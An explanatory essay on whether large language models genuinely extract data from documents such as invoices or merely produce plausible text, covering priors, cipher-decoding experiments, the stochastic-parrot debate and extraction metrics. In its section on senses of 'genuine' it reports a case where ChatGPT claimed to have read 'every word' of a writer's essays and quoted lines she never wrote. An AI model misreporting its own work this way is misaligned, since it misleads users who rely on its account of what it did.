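# Do large language models extract information or produce plausible text?

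## What information extraction asks of a language model

Information extraction is the task of turning the contents of documents into structured data, such as the rows of a database or the fields of a form. An accounts department might extract the supplier, date and total from every invoice, and a hospital might extract diagnoses and doses from doctors' letters. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), describes how researchers first automated this with hand-written patterns and later with classifiers trained on labelled text. Companies, hospitals and researchers now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for much of this work. People disagree about whether LLMs extract information or only write text that looks extracted.

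One invoice will serve as the example throughout. It gives the supplier's name as "Jonhson Tools Ltd", with the h and the n swapped. The date is 03/04/2026. The line items add up to 1,100.00, but the printed total is 1,010.00. The box for the customer's purchase-order number is empty. The customer's software has a schema, a formal list of fields with their names, types and descriptions, and requires a value or an explicit blank for each field.

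### Next-token prediction

In the technical sense, a language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice it works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the textbook, illustrate this with the string "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller amounts to other words. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Once "all" is in place the distribution changes, and "the" rises to 0.77. Each step computes

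p(next token | all earlier tokens)

and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its steps. For a prompt x and an answer of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, it is p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) and onwards to the end.

The formula makes no distinction among the earlier tokens. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which software converts the invoice to text, and the LLM receives that text along with the schema and an instruction to extract only the requested fields and leave missing ones null or empty. The model predicts each token of its answer from the instruction, the schema, the invoice and the part of the answer already written. The prediction therefore depends partly on the invoice, which is the source, meaning the document or data from which the values should come. When the model computes the first token of the supplier's name,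 "Jonhson" is among its inputs.

It is accurate to say that a language model only predicts the next token, but this does little to settle whether it extracts information or produces plausible text. Its predictions could depend heavily on the invoice or hardly at all, and the same formula would describe both cases.

### Source, parametric knowledge and prior

The prediction also depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers have the model predict the next token over billions of tokens of text and adjust the weights after each error. The model learns facts in the process. If a prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", even if the prompt includes no document. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric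 and Contextual Knowledge*, calls what a model stores in this way by its usual name, parametric knowledge.

Extraction needs some parametric knowledge. Without it, a model could not recognize that "Ltd" marks a company, or connect a field called "supplier" with the name at the top of the page. But the same knowledge also makes "Johnson" a much more likely string than "Jonhson".

The prior is the probability that a model assigns to an output before it receives the source. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares the prior over possible answers, p(answer | question), with p(answer | context, question). The study took 500 questions about official languages and put a false statement in front of each. One prompt stated that the official language of Brazil is French and then asked what the official language of Brazil is. The prior favours Portuguese. Qwen-2.5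 7B, a small open model, sometimes followed the context and sometimes did not. In some cases where it did not, the context had still moved a good deal of probability towards the false answer, which the printed answer alone would not show. An earlier measure, in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), gives the size of such a shift but not its direction, and is zero when the context changes nothing.

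Prior and source can therefore both contribute to one output, in varying proportions. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, measured the proportion for the crudest prior there is, the plain frequency of each token in training text. They showed that a model's prediction splits approximately into two factors:

p(token | context) ∝ p(token's frequency)^λ × L(token)

Here L is the part that depends on the context, and the exponent λ sets the strength of the frequency prior. The prior has full strength at λ = 1 and no effect at λ = 0, and below zero it makes common tokens less likely. Across 200 passages of Wikipedia text, λ started high and fell quickly as coherent text accumulated, dropping below zero in Llama-3.1-70B. λ stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, and it jumped back up where they spliced in a second, unrelated article, so length alone did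 not cause the fall.

The weight of this prior therefore depends on how much the context reveals about the next token, which is encouraging for anyone who supplies a document that contains the answer. However, Liu and colleagues worked with ordinary prose and single-token frequencies. The prior that would turn "Jonhson" into "Johnson" is richer because it also includes spelling, names and what invoices usually contain, and a low λ does not rule it out.

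These terms allow a stricter definition of extraction than the textbook's. A model extracts a value if it produces the value because the source states it, so that a different source would have led to a different value. The misspelling on the invoice lets us tell from the output whether the model did this. If the invoice had used the ordinary spelling, a correct answer would fit both the source and the prior, and nobody could tell which had produced it.

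### The steps of extraction

To fill in a field, a language model first has to find the value. On an invoice, for example, the total appears among subtotals, tax and amounts already paid. The model also has to match the value to the right entity and field, since an invoice names two companies and only one is the supplier. It has to copy the value exactly, and often then normalise it, which means rewriting it in a standard form such as an ISO date (year, month, day) or a currency code. If the source has no value, the model has to leave the field empty.

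*UNIKIE-BENCH* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of extraction tests for models that take images of documents, includes failures that correspond to most of these steps. One model returned a line of text near the address instead of the address. Another put the net total in the field for the gross amount. A tax figure of 2.32 came out as 4.32, and one output contained an address that was not on the page.

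Extraction is not always copying, because some values are normalised. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a news article reports that United Airlines raised its fares by $6 with effect from "Thursday" and that American Airlines followed. The finished record gives the effective date as 2006-10-26, which is not in the article but follows from "Thursday" and the date of the news. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which uses a collection of about 10,000 receipts and tickets, goes further and counts it as correct to infer US dollars from a New York address. These values still depend on the source and would change if it were different, so they meet the stricter definition even though they do not appear in the text.

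The same collection shows why the last step matters. A restaurant receipt has no place of departure, but the schema has a field for one because the same schema is used for train tickets. Wang and colleagues instruct the model to return an empty string in such cases.

All this describes the task, not how a model performs it. An LLM writes the whole record from left to right, one token at a time, and only experiments can show whether anything inside the model corresponds to finding or copying.

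Older systems kept the steps separate. Jurafsky and Martin explain the standard method, BIO tagging, in which a program assigns one label to every word of the input: B for the beginning of a name, I for a word inside it, and O for everything else. On the example invoice, "Jonhson" would get B-ORG (the beginning of an organisation), and "Tools" and "Ltd" would get I-ORG. A separate program could then normalise the labelled text. Such a system can miss the name or label the wrong words, but it outputs only labels, so the text it marks always comes from the source, including any typing errors.

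A generative model can choose any token in its vocabulary at each step of its answer. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) point out in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that it has no built-in way to refer to a place in its input, so it can only write out some text and leave other software to look for a match. A generative model can therefore return a value that is nowhere in the source. *Event Extraction in Large Language Model* (2025), a survey of systems that pull events out of text, lists this as a standing problem of generative methods, which sometimes name participants that the text does not contain. Semin and colleagues built a decoder that prevents this by blocking, while the model is writing a value, every token that would not continue some stretch of the input. The model then cannot write "Johnson" unless the source contains it, but it also cannot write 2006-10-26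 unless the source gives the date in that form.

People accept the risk for practical reasons. Hand-labelled training data is expensive, and classifiers trained on one sort of text do badly on another. An LLM needs only a prompt, and it can return a complete record, including the inferred values.

### Errors and how to count them

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a test of extraction from long PDF files, separates format errors from three kinds of content error. An omission leaves out a value that the source contains. A hallucination is a value that the source does not support, and it puts false information into whatever system uses the output next. An inaccurate value is wrong even though the source fills that field, because the model misread the source or took the value from the wrong place.

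The distinction between the second and third is unclear, since neither a tax figure of 4.32 nor an invented address appears on the page. Ferguson and colleagues use the human-made answer key to decide. If the model fills a field that is empty in the key, they count it as a hallucination.

Most studies summarize the errors in three figures. Precision is the share of the values in the output that are right. Recall is the share of the values in the source that the output gets right. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only if both are. Suppose an invoice contains ten of the values that a schema asks for. A model returns nine values, of which seven are right, one is a misread amount, and one is an invented number in a field that should be empty. It omits two values that are in the invoice. Its precision is 7/9 (78%), its recall is 7/10 (70%), and its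 F1 is 74%.

- Precision = 7 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.78
- Recall = 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70
- F1 = 2 × 0.78 × 0.70 ÷ (0.78 + 0.70) ≈ 0.74

A second model that gets seven right, misreads two and omits one has the same precision, recall and F1, but it has invented nothing. F1 alone is therefore of little use to someone who cares mainly about invented values. It also doesn't measure how many documents were extracted entirely correctly, which a company needs to know if it wants to post invoices without a human check. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) therefore reports a document-level score alongside F1. Both models would score zero on it for this invoice.

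### A reader and a guesser

Two people could fill in the schema for the invoice from Jonhson Tools in different ways. The reader reports what is on the page, while the guesser, who has seen many invoices, writes the most usual value for each field.

| Field | On the invoice | Reader | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Jonhson Tools Ltd | Jonhson Tools Ltd | Johnson Tools Ltd |
| Date, in ISO form | 03/04/2026 | 2026-04-03 or 2026-03-04, depending on other evidence on the page; a query if there is none | Whichever order is more common |
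| Line items | Amounts that add up to 1,100.00 | The same amounts | The same amounts, or one of them altered to fit the printed total |
| Total | 1,010.00 | 1,010.00 | 1,100.00 |
| Purchase order | Empty | Empty | A number in the usual format |

The guesser's record looks more like a normal invoice than the real one does, so a person skimming the output would probably accept it. Wang and colleagues found such errors in actual models, including swapped days and months, invented invoice numbers, and prices changed to make the total add up.

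The reader's total is the faithful answer even though it may well be the supplier's mistake, because faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports an output, whether or not the output is true. An accountant who wants to catch the discrepancy needs the record to show 1,010.00 next to the line items that contradict it.

The guesser's total of 1,100.00 is the odd entry in the table. It could only come from looking at the line items, so this guess also uses the page, along with the expectation that totals are sums. Because a wrong value can depend partly on the source, asking whether the model uses the document is too coarse. The question for each field is whether the value printed there determined the value in the output.

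Critics hold that an LLM always guesses, because it only produces likely text, and that its correct values are guesses that happened to match the page. Others hold that a model that returns "Jonhson", misspelled as it is on the page, has read the name and copied it, whatever the procedure is called. Both sides accept that the model computes p(next token | all earlier tokens) and that the earlier tokens include the invoice. They disagree about what the computation does with the invoice, and so about whether a value such as 1,010.00 appears in the output because it was on the invoice.

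## The case that models only produce plausible text

The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors made the best-known arguments for this view before ChatGPT existed, and those arguments were about meaning rather than extraction. Researchers at Princeton University later reached a related conclusion by experiment. Their version matters more for invoices because it predicts which values a model will get wrong.

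### Form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between a piece of language and the intent behind it, which usually concerns something outside language. On their account, understanding an expression means recovering that intent. A language model is trained only to predict strings from other strings. The intents are never in the data, and Bender and Koller hold that no amount of extra text makes up for this.

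Bender and Koller illustrate the point with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. He then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, since the replies only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. O has no idea what a coconut is, but the message resembles others that B used to answer with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that, and A may well be satisfied. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller argue that A had been supplying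 the meaning of O's messages.

Little of Bender and Koller's argument concerns extraction. Copying "Jonhson Tools Ltd" from the top of a page into a field called "supplier" relates one string to another, and the octopus in their thought experiment could do it without knowing what a tool is. They come close to granting this. They exempt systems trained on reading-comprehension data, because such data marks relations between pieces of text. They also allow that a model that summarises a text when the prompt ends in "tl;dr" could be said to have "learned to reliably find instances of the relation without understanding the text", which would be enough for an accounts department. The argument also applies only partly to current LLMs, because developers train them further on instructions and human preferences after the next-token stage.

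The catapult episode contains something like a failed extraction, since O's reply would have been the same if A had described a different catapult. But O fails there because he matches messages crudely, and the argument about meaning doesn't depend on crude matching. If B had habitually repeated A's measurements back to her, a good predictor of B would have learned to repeat them too.

Bender and Koller cite experiments in which BERT, an earlier language model, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the test items, so that particular words no longer predicted the answers. A high score on an extraction test could likewise come from regularities in the documents.

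### Stochastic parrots

The phrase most people now associate with this view, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), a paper mainly about the social risks of ever larger models. They describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". In their account, the output seems coherent because people read it as if somebody meant something by it.

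This definition mentions training data and probabilities but no input document. Read literally, it would fit a program that fills in an invoice record without having an invoice. Read more generously, "how they combine" could include how the output combines with the text in the prompt, in which case a parrot could copy "Jonhson". Because the definition leaves both readings open, it cannot settle whether LLMs extract information.

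Machine translation is the paper's closest case to extraction, since it starts from a source that somebody wrote and meant. Bender, Gebru and colleagues recount how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated the Arabic for "good morning" in his Facebook post as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. They worry that fluent output hides such errors from anyone who cannot read the original. A clerk who receives a tidy record for "Johnson Tools Ltd" and never opens the invoice could miss an error in the same way. Readers can't judge from fluency whether the software ignored the post, and the mistranslation doesn't show that it did.

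### The shift-cipher test

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from what training rewards. (Autoregression is next-word prediction.) They predicted that a system shaped by this task would be worse at producing improbable strings even when the task has exactly one right answer and probability should be irrelevant. Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

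The last factor is the prior. The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well a candidate output accounts for the input. In a task with one right answer, every wrong candidate has a likelihood of zero, so the prior has no effect. But a neural network rarely learns the likelihood that exactly. It gives several candidates a nonzero likelihood, and the prior then helps determine which one it produces. McCoy and colleagues claim only that an LLM should behave much like a system that computes the two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

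They tested this with shift ciphers, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The most common one online is rot-13, with a shift of 13, which turns "owl" into "bjy" and "own" into "bja". Suppose a model has to decode a sentence that ends "a bridge of their bjy". It reads the letters well enough that "bjy" is 50 times as probable if the word is "owl" as if it is "own". But "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of that sentence, so the model will favour "own" by 1,000 ÷ 50, or 20 to 1. If its reading improves until "bjy" is 10,000 times as probable if the word is "owl", the model will favour "owl" by 10 to 1, although the prior has not changed.

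In the "own" case, the model also assigns the highest probability to the wrong answer given the input, so choosing its most probable answer would not help. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, found something similar in small open models on tests of mathematics, medicine and code. Among repeated answers to the same prompt, the more probable ones were not consistently right.

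For the main experiment, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They swapped in unlikely words to make less probable versions, then shuffled the words to make very improbable ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Once encoded, all three sets were about equally improbable. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. Other tasks with a single right answer showed the same pattern.

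| Task | Model | Most probable answers | Least probable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
| Turning Pig Latin into English | GPT-4 | 83% | 28% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | o1 (preview) | 92% | 47% |

A second experiment is closer to the case of the misspelled supplier. The researchers took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to an unlikely word with nearly the same spelling, and encoded the result. GPT-4 turned "owl" into "own", "otters" into "others" and "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 produced the expected word more often than the correct one. McCoy and colleagues note that this habit can be useful, for example when a model fixes a typing error. It is a problem when someone needs the supplier's name as printed.

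The errors also changed in kind as the task became less familiar. With rot-13, GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct text. With a shift of 10, which is rare online, the average was 68.4, and some answers were famous quotations. For one sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper, GPT-4 produced the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". This fits the Bayesian account, in which a model's answer depends more on the prior when the model can get less from the input.

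Some errors had another cause. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a "decision" as one about a "decryption", even though "decryption" is the less common word. It apparently picked up the word from the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding. The wording of the instructions and schema in an extraction prompt could affect the extracted values in the same way.

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and again found that probability affected accuracy. They claim that "X is harder than Y" for LLMs and explicitly reject the reading that LLMs can't do X.

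### Reasoning models

OpenAI trained o1 to work through problems in a long chain of reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the preview version the same kinds of task. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. This gap was slightly larger in percentage points than GPT-4's, but o1 decoded improbable text almost as often as GPT-4 had decoded ordinary text. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

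o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. When the researchers made the sorting harder by using only words that began with the letter i, the common version came out ahead again. A model that makes no errors cannot show an effect on accuracy, so improvement may remove the effect or may only push it into harder cases.

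It is unclear how much of this bias towards common answers remains in the models of 2026, because the nearest recent tests measure other things. Counting was one of the original tasks, and GPT-4 had answered 30 when there were 29 letters, because 30 is more common in text. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six newer models counted letters correctly in 80.3% of attempts without reasoning and 99.3% with it, and the two Claude models among them made no errors either way. That is a large improvement, but the test did not compare common numbers with rare ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) found that eight leading models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Performance fell by over 20% when well-known problems were disguised. So familiar patterns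 still lead models to wrong answers, at least in problems that people also find misleading. Neither study is a sound basis for estimating an error rate on invoices.

Critics also question whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which removing half of a model's reasoning steps barely hurt its performance, which suggests that the written steps may not produce the answer. If so, a model that writes "the total is at the bottom right" before giving a total has not shown that it took the number from there.

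### What the cipher results imply

The figures for improbable text, however, suggest that the models do decode. Nobody could arrive at "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" by guessing what English sentences usually look like. Whenever GPT-4 decoded such a string correctly, it must have used the ciphertext, and o1 did this nearly half the time. The errors depend on the ciphertext too. A model that returns "a bridge of their own" has decoded every word except the last, and two of the three letters in "own" are correct.

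*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an answer from GPT-4o that shows the influence of both plausibility and the input. GPT-4o was asked to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3, which gives "rakibo zlmqwe". It described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". It replaced the first nonsense word with an English one and decoded the second letter by letter, although "zlmqwe" has almost no prior probability. This is a single example, but a system that only produced plausible text would not have written "zlmqwe".

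Sensitivity to probability shows that the prior contributes to the output, but the model may still use the source, and the Bayesian argument includes a factor for it.

A prior can also help a model recover what a source contains. In autumn 2026, people using general-purpose LLMs solved dozens of historical ciphers. According to *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, most of the ciphers that were still unsolved in mid-September on a list kept by Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, had since been solved. One was an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, written in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. The engineer Carter Church solved it in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model transcribed the marks from a blurry scan of a 1969 journal and broke the code (The News International, *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours*,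 2026).

Codebreakers need a preference for plausible text. If the key to a shift cipher is unknown, the message has 25 possible decodings, and codebreakers can identify the right one only because it reads like language. But the ciphertext still severely limits the choice. Any competent model can write a believable Napoleonic dispatch, but a solution must make sense of every line of symbols using the same key. Church also asked Tomokiyo to verify the result.

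The prior helps here because the hidden message was ordinary military prose. In the experiment with "owl" and "own", the researchers deliberately made the correct text odd, so the same preference for plausible text led the models to make mistakes. Invoices contain both ordinary and odd text. Expectations about company names may help a model read a smudged "Ltd", but they may also lead it to change "Jonhson" to "Johnson" when the invoice says "Jonhson".

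### What the view predicts for extraction

Taken strictly, the claim that models only produce plausible text implies that a record depends on the type of document and hardly at all on the values in it. If somebody changed the total on the example invoice from 1,010.00 to 7,316.40, the model would not be especially likely to return the new figure. This is easy to check with a substitution test, which replaces a value in the source with an unlikely one to see whether the output changes to match. Defenders of LLMs expect that it will, because the model predicts each token from a context that includes the invoice.

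The version that McCoy and colleagues support is harder to refute. It allows that the output usually follows the source and predicts where it will fail:

- Models should get expected values right more often than unexpected ones, even when both are equally legible.
- Wrong values should tend to look more normal than the right ones, as "Johnson" does.
- The tendency should be stronger where the source is harder to use, for instance because a scan is blurred or the task is unfamiliar.

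Names are an obvious test, because many are hard to predict from the surrounding text. In *CipherBank* (2025), a set of decryption tests, all models made many errors on names under two of the harder ciphers. One failed decryption consisted of a stock address, "123 Main St, Apt 4B, New York", with the phone number 555-1234. A model that only produced plausible text would fill in a purchase-order number in the same way.

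Such errors may also be hard to catch with a score that rewards general resemblance. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), a model decoded "Patients with hypertension" as "patience with your expectations". The rest of the sentence, about monitoring blood pressure, was correct except that "their" became "your". The output lost the diagnosis, which is the value a hospital would want to extract, but still scored 0.95 on a measure where the study takes high values to imply good comprehension.

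## The case that models read their input, and the view that it is a matter of degree

Training rewards a model only for predicting text well. Critics rely on this fact, but the case that models read their input also starts from it. A model can predict much of its training text well only by using what came earlier in the same document.

### What training rewards

Suppose that the training text contains an invoice for 1,010.00, followed by an email in which the customer writes "the total is 1,010.00". To predict the amount in the email well, a model has to find it in the invoice. Training scores a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text, so lower is better. A model that has learned only what totals usually look like might give 1,010.00 a probability of 1 in 10,000, for a score of 9.2 (in natural logarithms). A model that finds the total in the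 invoice and gives it a probability of 0.9 scores 0.1. Training on passages like this therefore favours whatever computation finds the total. If this argument, the argument from conditional prediction, is right, the fact that a model only predicts the next token is no objection to the claim that it reads its input.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves a related theorem about distinguishers, which are programs that can tell a model's text from real text. If a distinguisher succeeds on the next k tokens of a model's output, the model's next-token error can be lowered. A program that compares the total in the email with the total on the invoice would be a distinguisher, because the two nearly always agree in real correspondence and hardly ever would if a model guessed the total. Such a model's next-token error could therefore be lower, although the theorem doesn't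 guarantee that training will lower it.

Training rewards a model more for reading some details than others. Suppose that 95% of the invoices in the training text are in pounds and the rest in euros. A model that ignores the currency and always gives pounds a probability of 0.95 has an average score of about 0.2, so reading the currency could improve its score by at most 0.2, compared with about 9 for reading the invoice total. For the misspelled supplier name, training may even favour the wrong answer. A customer who writes an email about the invoice will probably spell the name "Johnson", and a model trained on many such pairs of texts learns to correct the spelling.

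The argument also leaves open what computation the model learns. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, notes that even famous critics of neural networks accept that a network could implement structured operations on symbols. The dispute is over whether networks learn to do so from such a simple objective. Pavlick holds that test scores can't settle this, because one can infer little about the mechanism from a good score. The evidence has to be causal and come from inside the model. A pattern of activity that seems to represent the supplier's name may be a by-product unless changing it also changes the output. Researchers now test for this when they study how models bind values to entities.

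In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object to the word "just". They compare a system that answers questions about baseball with one that gives baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why only one of them can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. The explanation has to include what each system has learned about how tokens relate to one another. They point to attention, the part of the network that lets each prediction use information about many earlier tokens. They concede that a model that used only the previous token might deserve to be called a mere next-token predictor.

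Attention makes the printed total available when the model fills in the field, but that doesn't show that the model uses it. Their other argument is that a model tuned to answer questions has become more than a predictor, just as Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers adapted it for children. This argument is weaker here because, although it may be a good reason to call the model a question answerer, it isn't evidence about where a particular answer came from.

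Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that "just autocomplete" is true of pretraining but that people mistake it for a description of the whole system. Lin distinguishes a model's parametric knowledge from the text in its input and from external stores that the surrounding software may search. The Association for Psychological Science warns authors that LLMs can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin replies that one should ask which prompts and tools produced the text and how anyone checked it. The same questions apply to extraction, because the same model may receive an invoice as text, as an image or only as a link that is never opened.

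### Whether a model's words refer to anything

Bender and Koller's argument was about meaning, and philosophers have answered it in those terms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether a model can be said to understand what it reads and writes.

The best-known reply is Mandelkern and Linzen's *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). They ask the reader to imagine Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats it in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not be saying anything about anyone.

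Mandelkern and Linzen explain the difference with externalism, the theory that a word's reference depends on things outside the speaker's mind, such as the history of its use. Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano, and the ants don't. A model's training text also consists of words with such histories, so its words could refer to things even if the model has never experienced them. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also apply externalism to AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). Pavlick illustrates the idea with a grandmother, Jean Pavlick. Readers who never met her can still refer to her, because they got the name from someone who did.

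Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history alone leaves too many candidates for what the word refers to. English speakers' use of "water" traces back to encounters with H₂O, but all of those were also encounters with oxygen, so the history doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Ostertag adds that the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work inspired this kind of externalism, required more than a chain of use. For Kripke, a person who picks up a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss this requirement, leave open whether models can have such intentions, and say they have no decisive argument that models' words refer.

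Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that only a speaker's intention settles whether "bat" means the animal or the thing used in cricket, and that models can't have such intentions. One of their reasons is that a model encodes both uses as the same vector (a list of numbers). This is true of the vector that enters the network, but later layers combine it with information from the surrounding words, which weakens the point. They think readers supply the meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text, but they accept that people can learn things from the output.

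Other writers reject the shared assumptions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the stochastic-parrot argument works only if meaning depends on reference and intention. In distributional semantics, a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, keep an ordinary theory of meaning but call it "a low bar". In their view, a chatbot's sentence about Madrid gets its meaning from the conventions of English, and the chatbot needs no mind for this.

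None of this seems to help an accounts department check a supplier's name, but one concession by Hattiangadi and Schoubye does bear on extraction. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because Carson meant the original and the machine preserved her text. A careless copy by hand might not be meaningful. They deny that an LLM preserves the meaning of its training data this way, but copying a name from an invoice in the prompt is much more like photocopying. Somebody at Jonhson Tools meant the name, so if the process preserves the string, the record should inherit its meaning even by the critics' standard. Whether the process does this is an empirical question about the model.

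### Three senses of "genuine"

A person who asks whether an LLM "genuinely" extracts information could be asking whether the value in the output is there because of the value in the source (dependence), whether the model grasps what the words refer to (understanding), or whether a user can act on the value without checking it (reliability). These are separate properties. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) treats a similar question, whether coherence, grounding and competence go together in AI systems, as one to investigate.

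A program's output can depend on its input even if the program doesn't understand the input and the output isn't reliable. Tesseract is a conventional optical character recognition (OCR) program, which turns images of text into characters. When Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) ran it on Arabic books in *Reading or Guessing?*, its median character error rate was 24.6%. That is too many mistakes for anyone to rely on the transcript, and nobody thinks Tesseract understands Arabic, but its output still comes from the page.

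An accountant who fills in the form from memory, without opening the invoice, understands every field, but the values don't depend on that invoice and many will be wrong. A process can also be reliable without any understanding or use of the input. At a company with only British suppliers, a one-line program that writes "GBP" in the currency field of every record may never make a mistake.

Stone and Stojnić discuss an exchange in which the output was meaningful but neither dependent on its source nor reliable. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent, and gave it links to them. It praised the first as "a stunning piece". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that she had not written. The system had not retrieved the essays. Stone and Stojnić's point is that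 its sentences had to mean something in order to be false. The case also shows that when a model seems to ignore its source, the product may never have given it the source.

The dispute over extraction is mainly about whether a model's output depends on its input, but people often argue about this with evidence about something else. Critics argue that because the model doesn't understand invoices, the values don't come from the invoice. That doesn't follow, since Tesseract reads text from invoices without understanding them. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues against the view that models are stochastic parrots. Even if the strong version of that view were right, and token statistics and surface-level patterns could ultimately explain what models do, a model could still copy a misspelling like "Jonhson" from its input.

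Enthusiasts make the reverse mistake when they take a high score as proof of reading. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues more carefully that models trained to reason are no longer mere parrots but are still not bound by truth. Companies mostly want reliability, but they can't ignore whether the output depends on the input, because a system that guesses well on ordinary invoices can get an unusual one wrong without warning.

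### The gain from the source

According to a third view, source and prior both shape every output, and the useful question is how much each contributes. The balance varies even for the same model. Augenstein reports that when models check claims, they often rely more on the document if it conflicts with their stored knowledge, but in common-sense question answering, where conflicts are fewer, they rely more on stored knowledge.

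A measure for a single value v compares its probability with and without the source:

gain(v) = log p(v | source, question) − log p(v | question)

For the total on the example invoice, the probability might rise from 0.0001 to 0.9 when the model receives the invoice, a gain of 9.1. If the invoice also shows a pound sign, the probability of "GBP" might rise from 0.95 to 0.99, a gain of 0.04. On an invoice in euros, the probability of "GBP" might fall from 0.95 to 0.02, a gain of −3.9.

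The gain can never be larger than −log p(v | question), because no probability can exceed 1. For "GBP" that limit is 0.05, so the gain would be small even if the model read the pound sign. A large gain also doesn't prove that the model read the value, since a German address would raise the probability of "EUR" even on an invoice with no currency printed on it. The gain for the wrong total, 1,100.00, is probably positive, because the line items add up to it. The formula measures how much the source as a whole raises the model's probability for an output, whether or not the output is correct.

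Averaging the gain over all possible answers, each weighted by its probability given the source, produces the persuasion score from *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*:

persuasion = Σ p(a | source, question) × gain(a)

The same study averages this again over many contexts to get a model's susceptibility, which measures how easily text of any kind can change its answers about a given person or place. In the one model the study examined most closely, susceptibility was lower for entities common in the training data. If this holds for invoices, a model should be less likely to report an unexpected address correctly for a famous supplier than for an obscure one.

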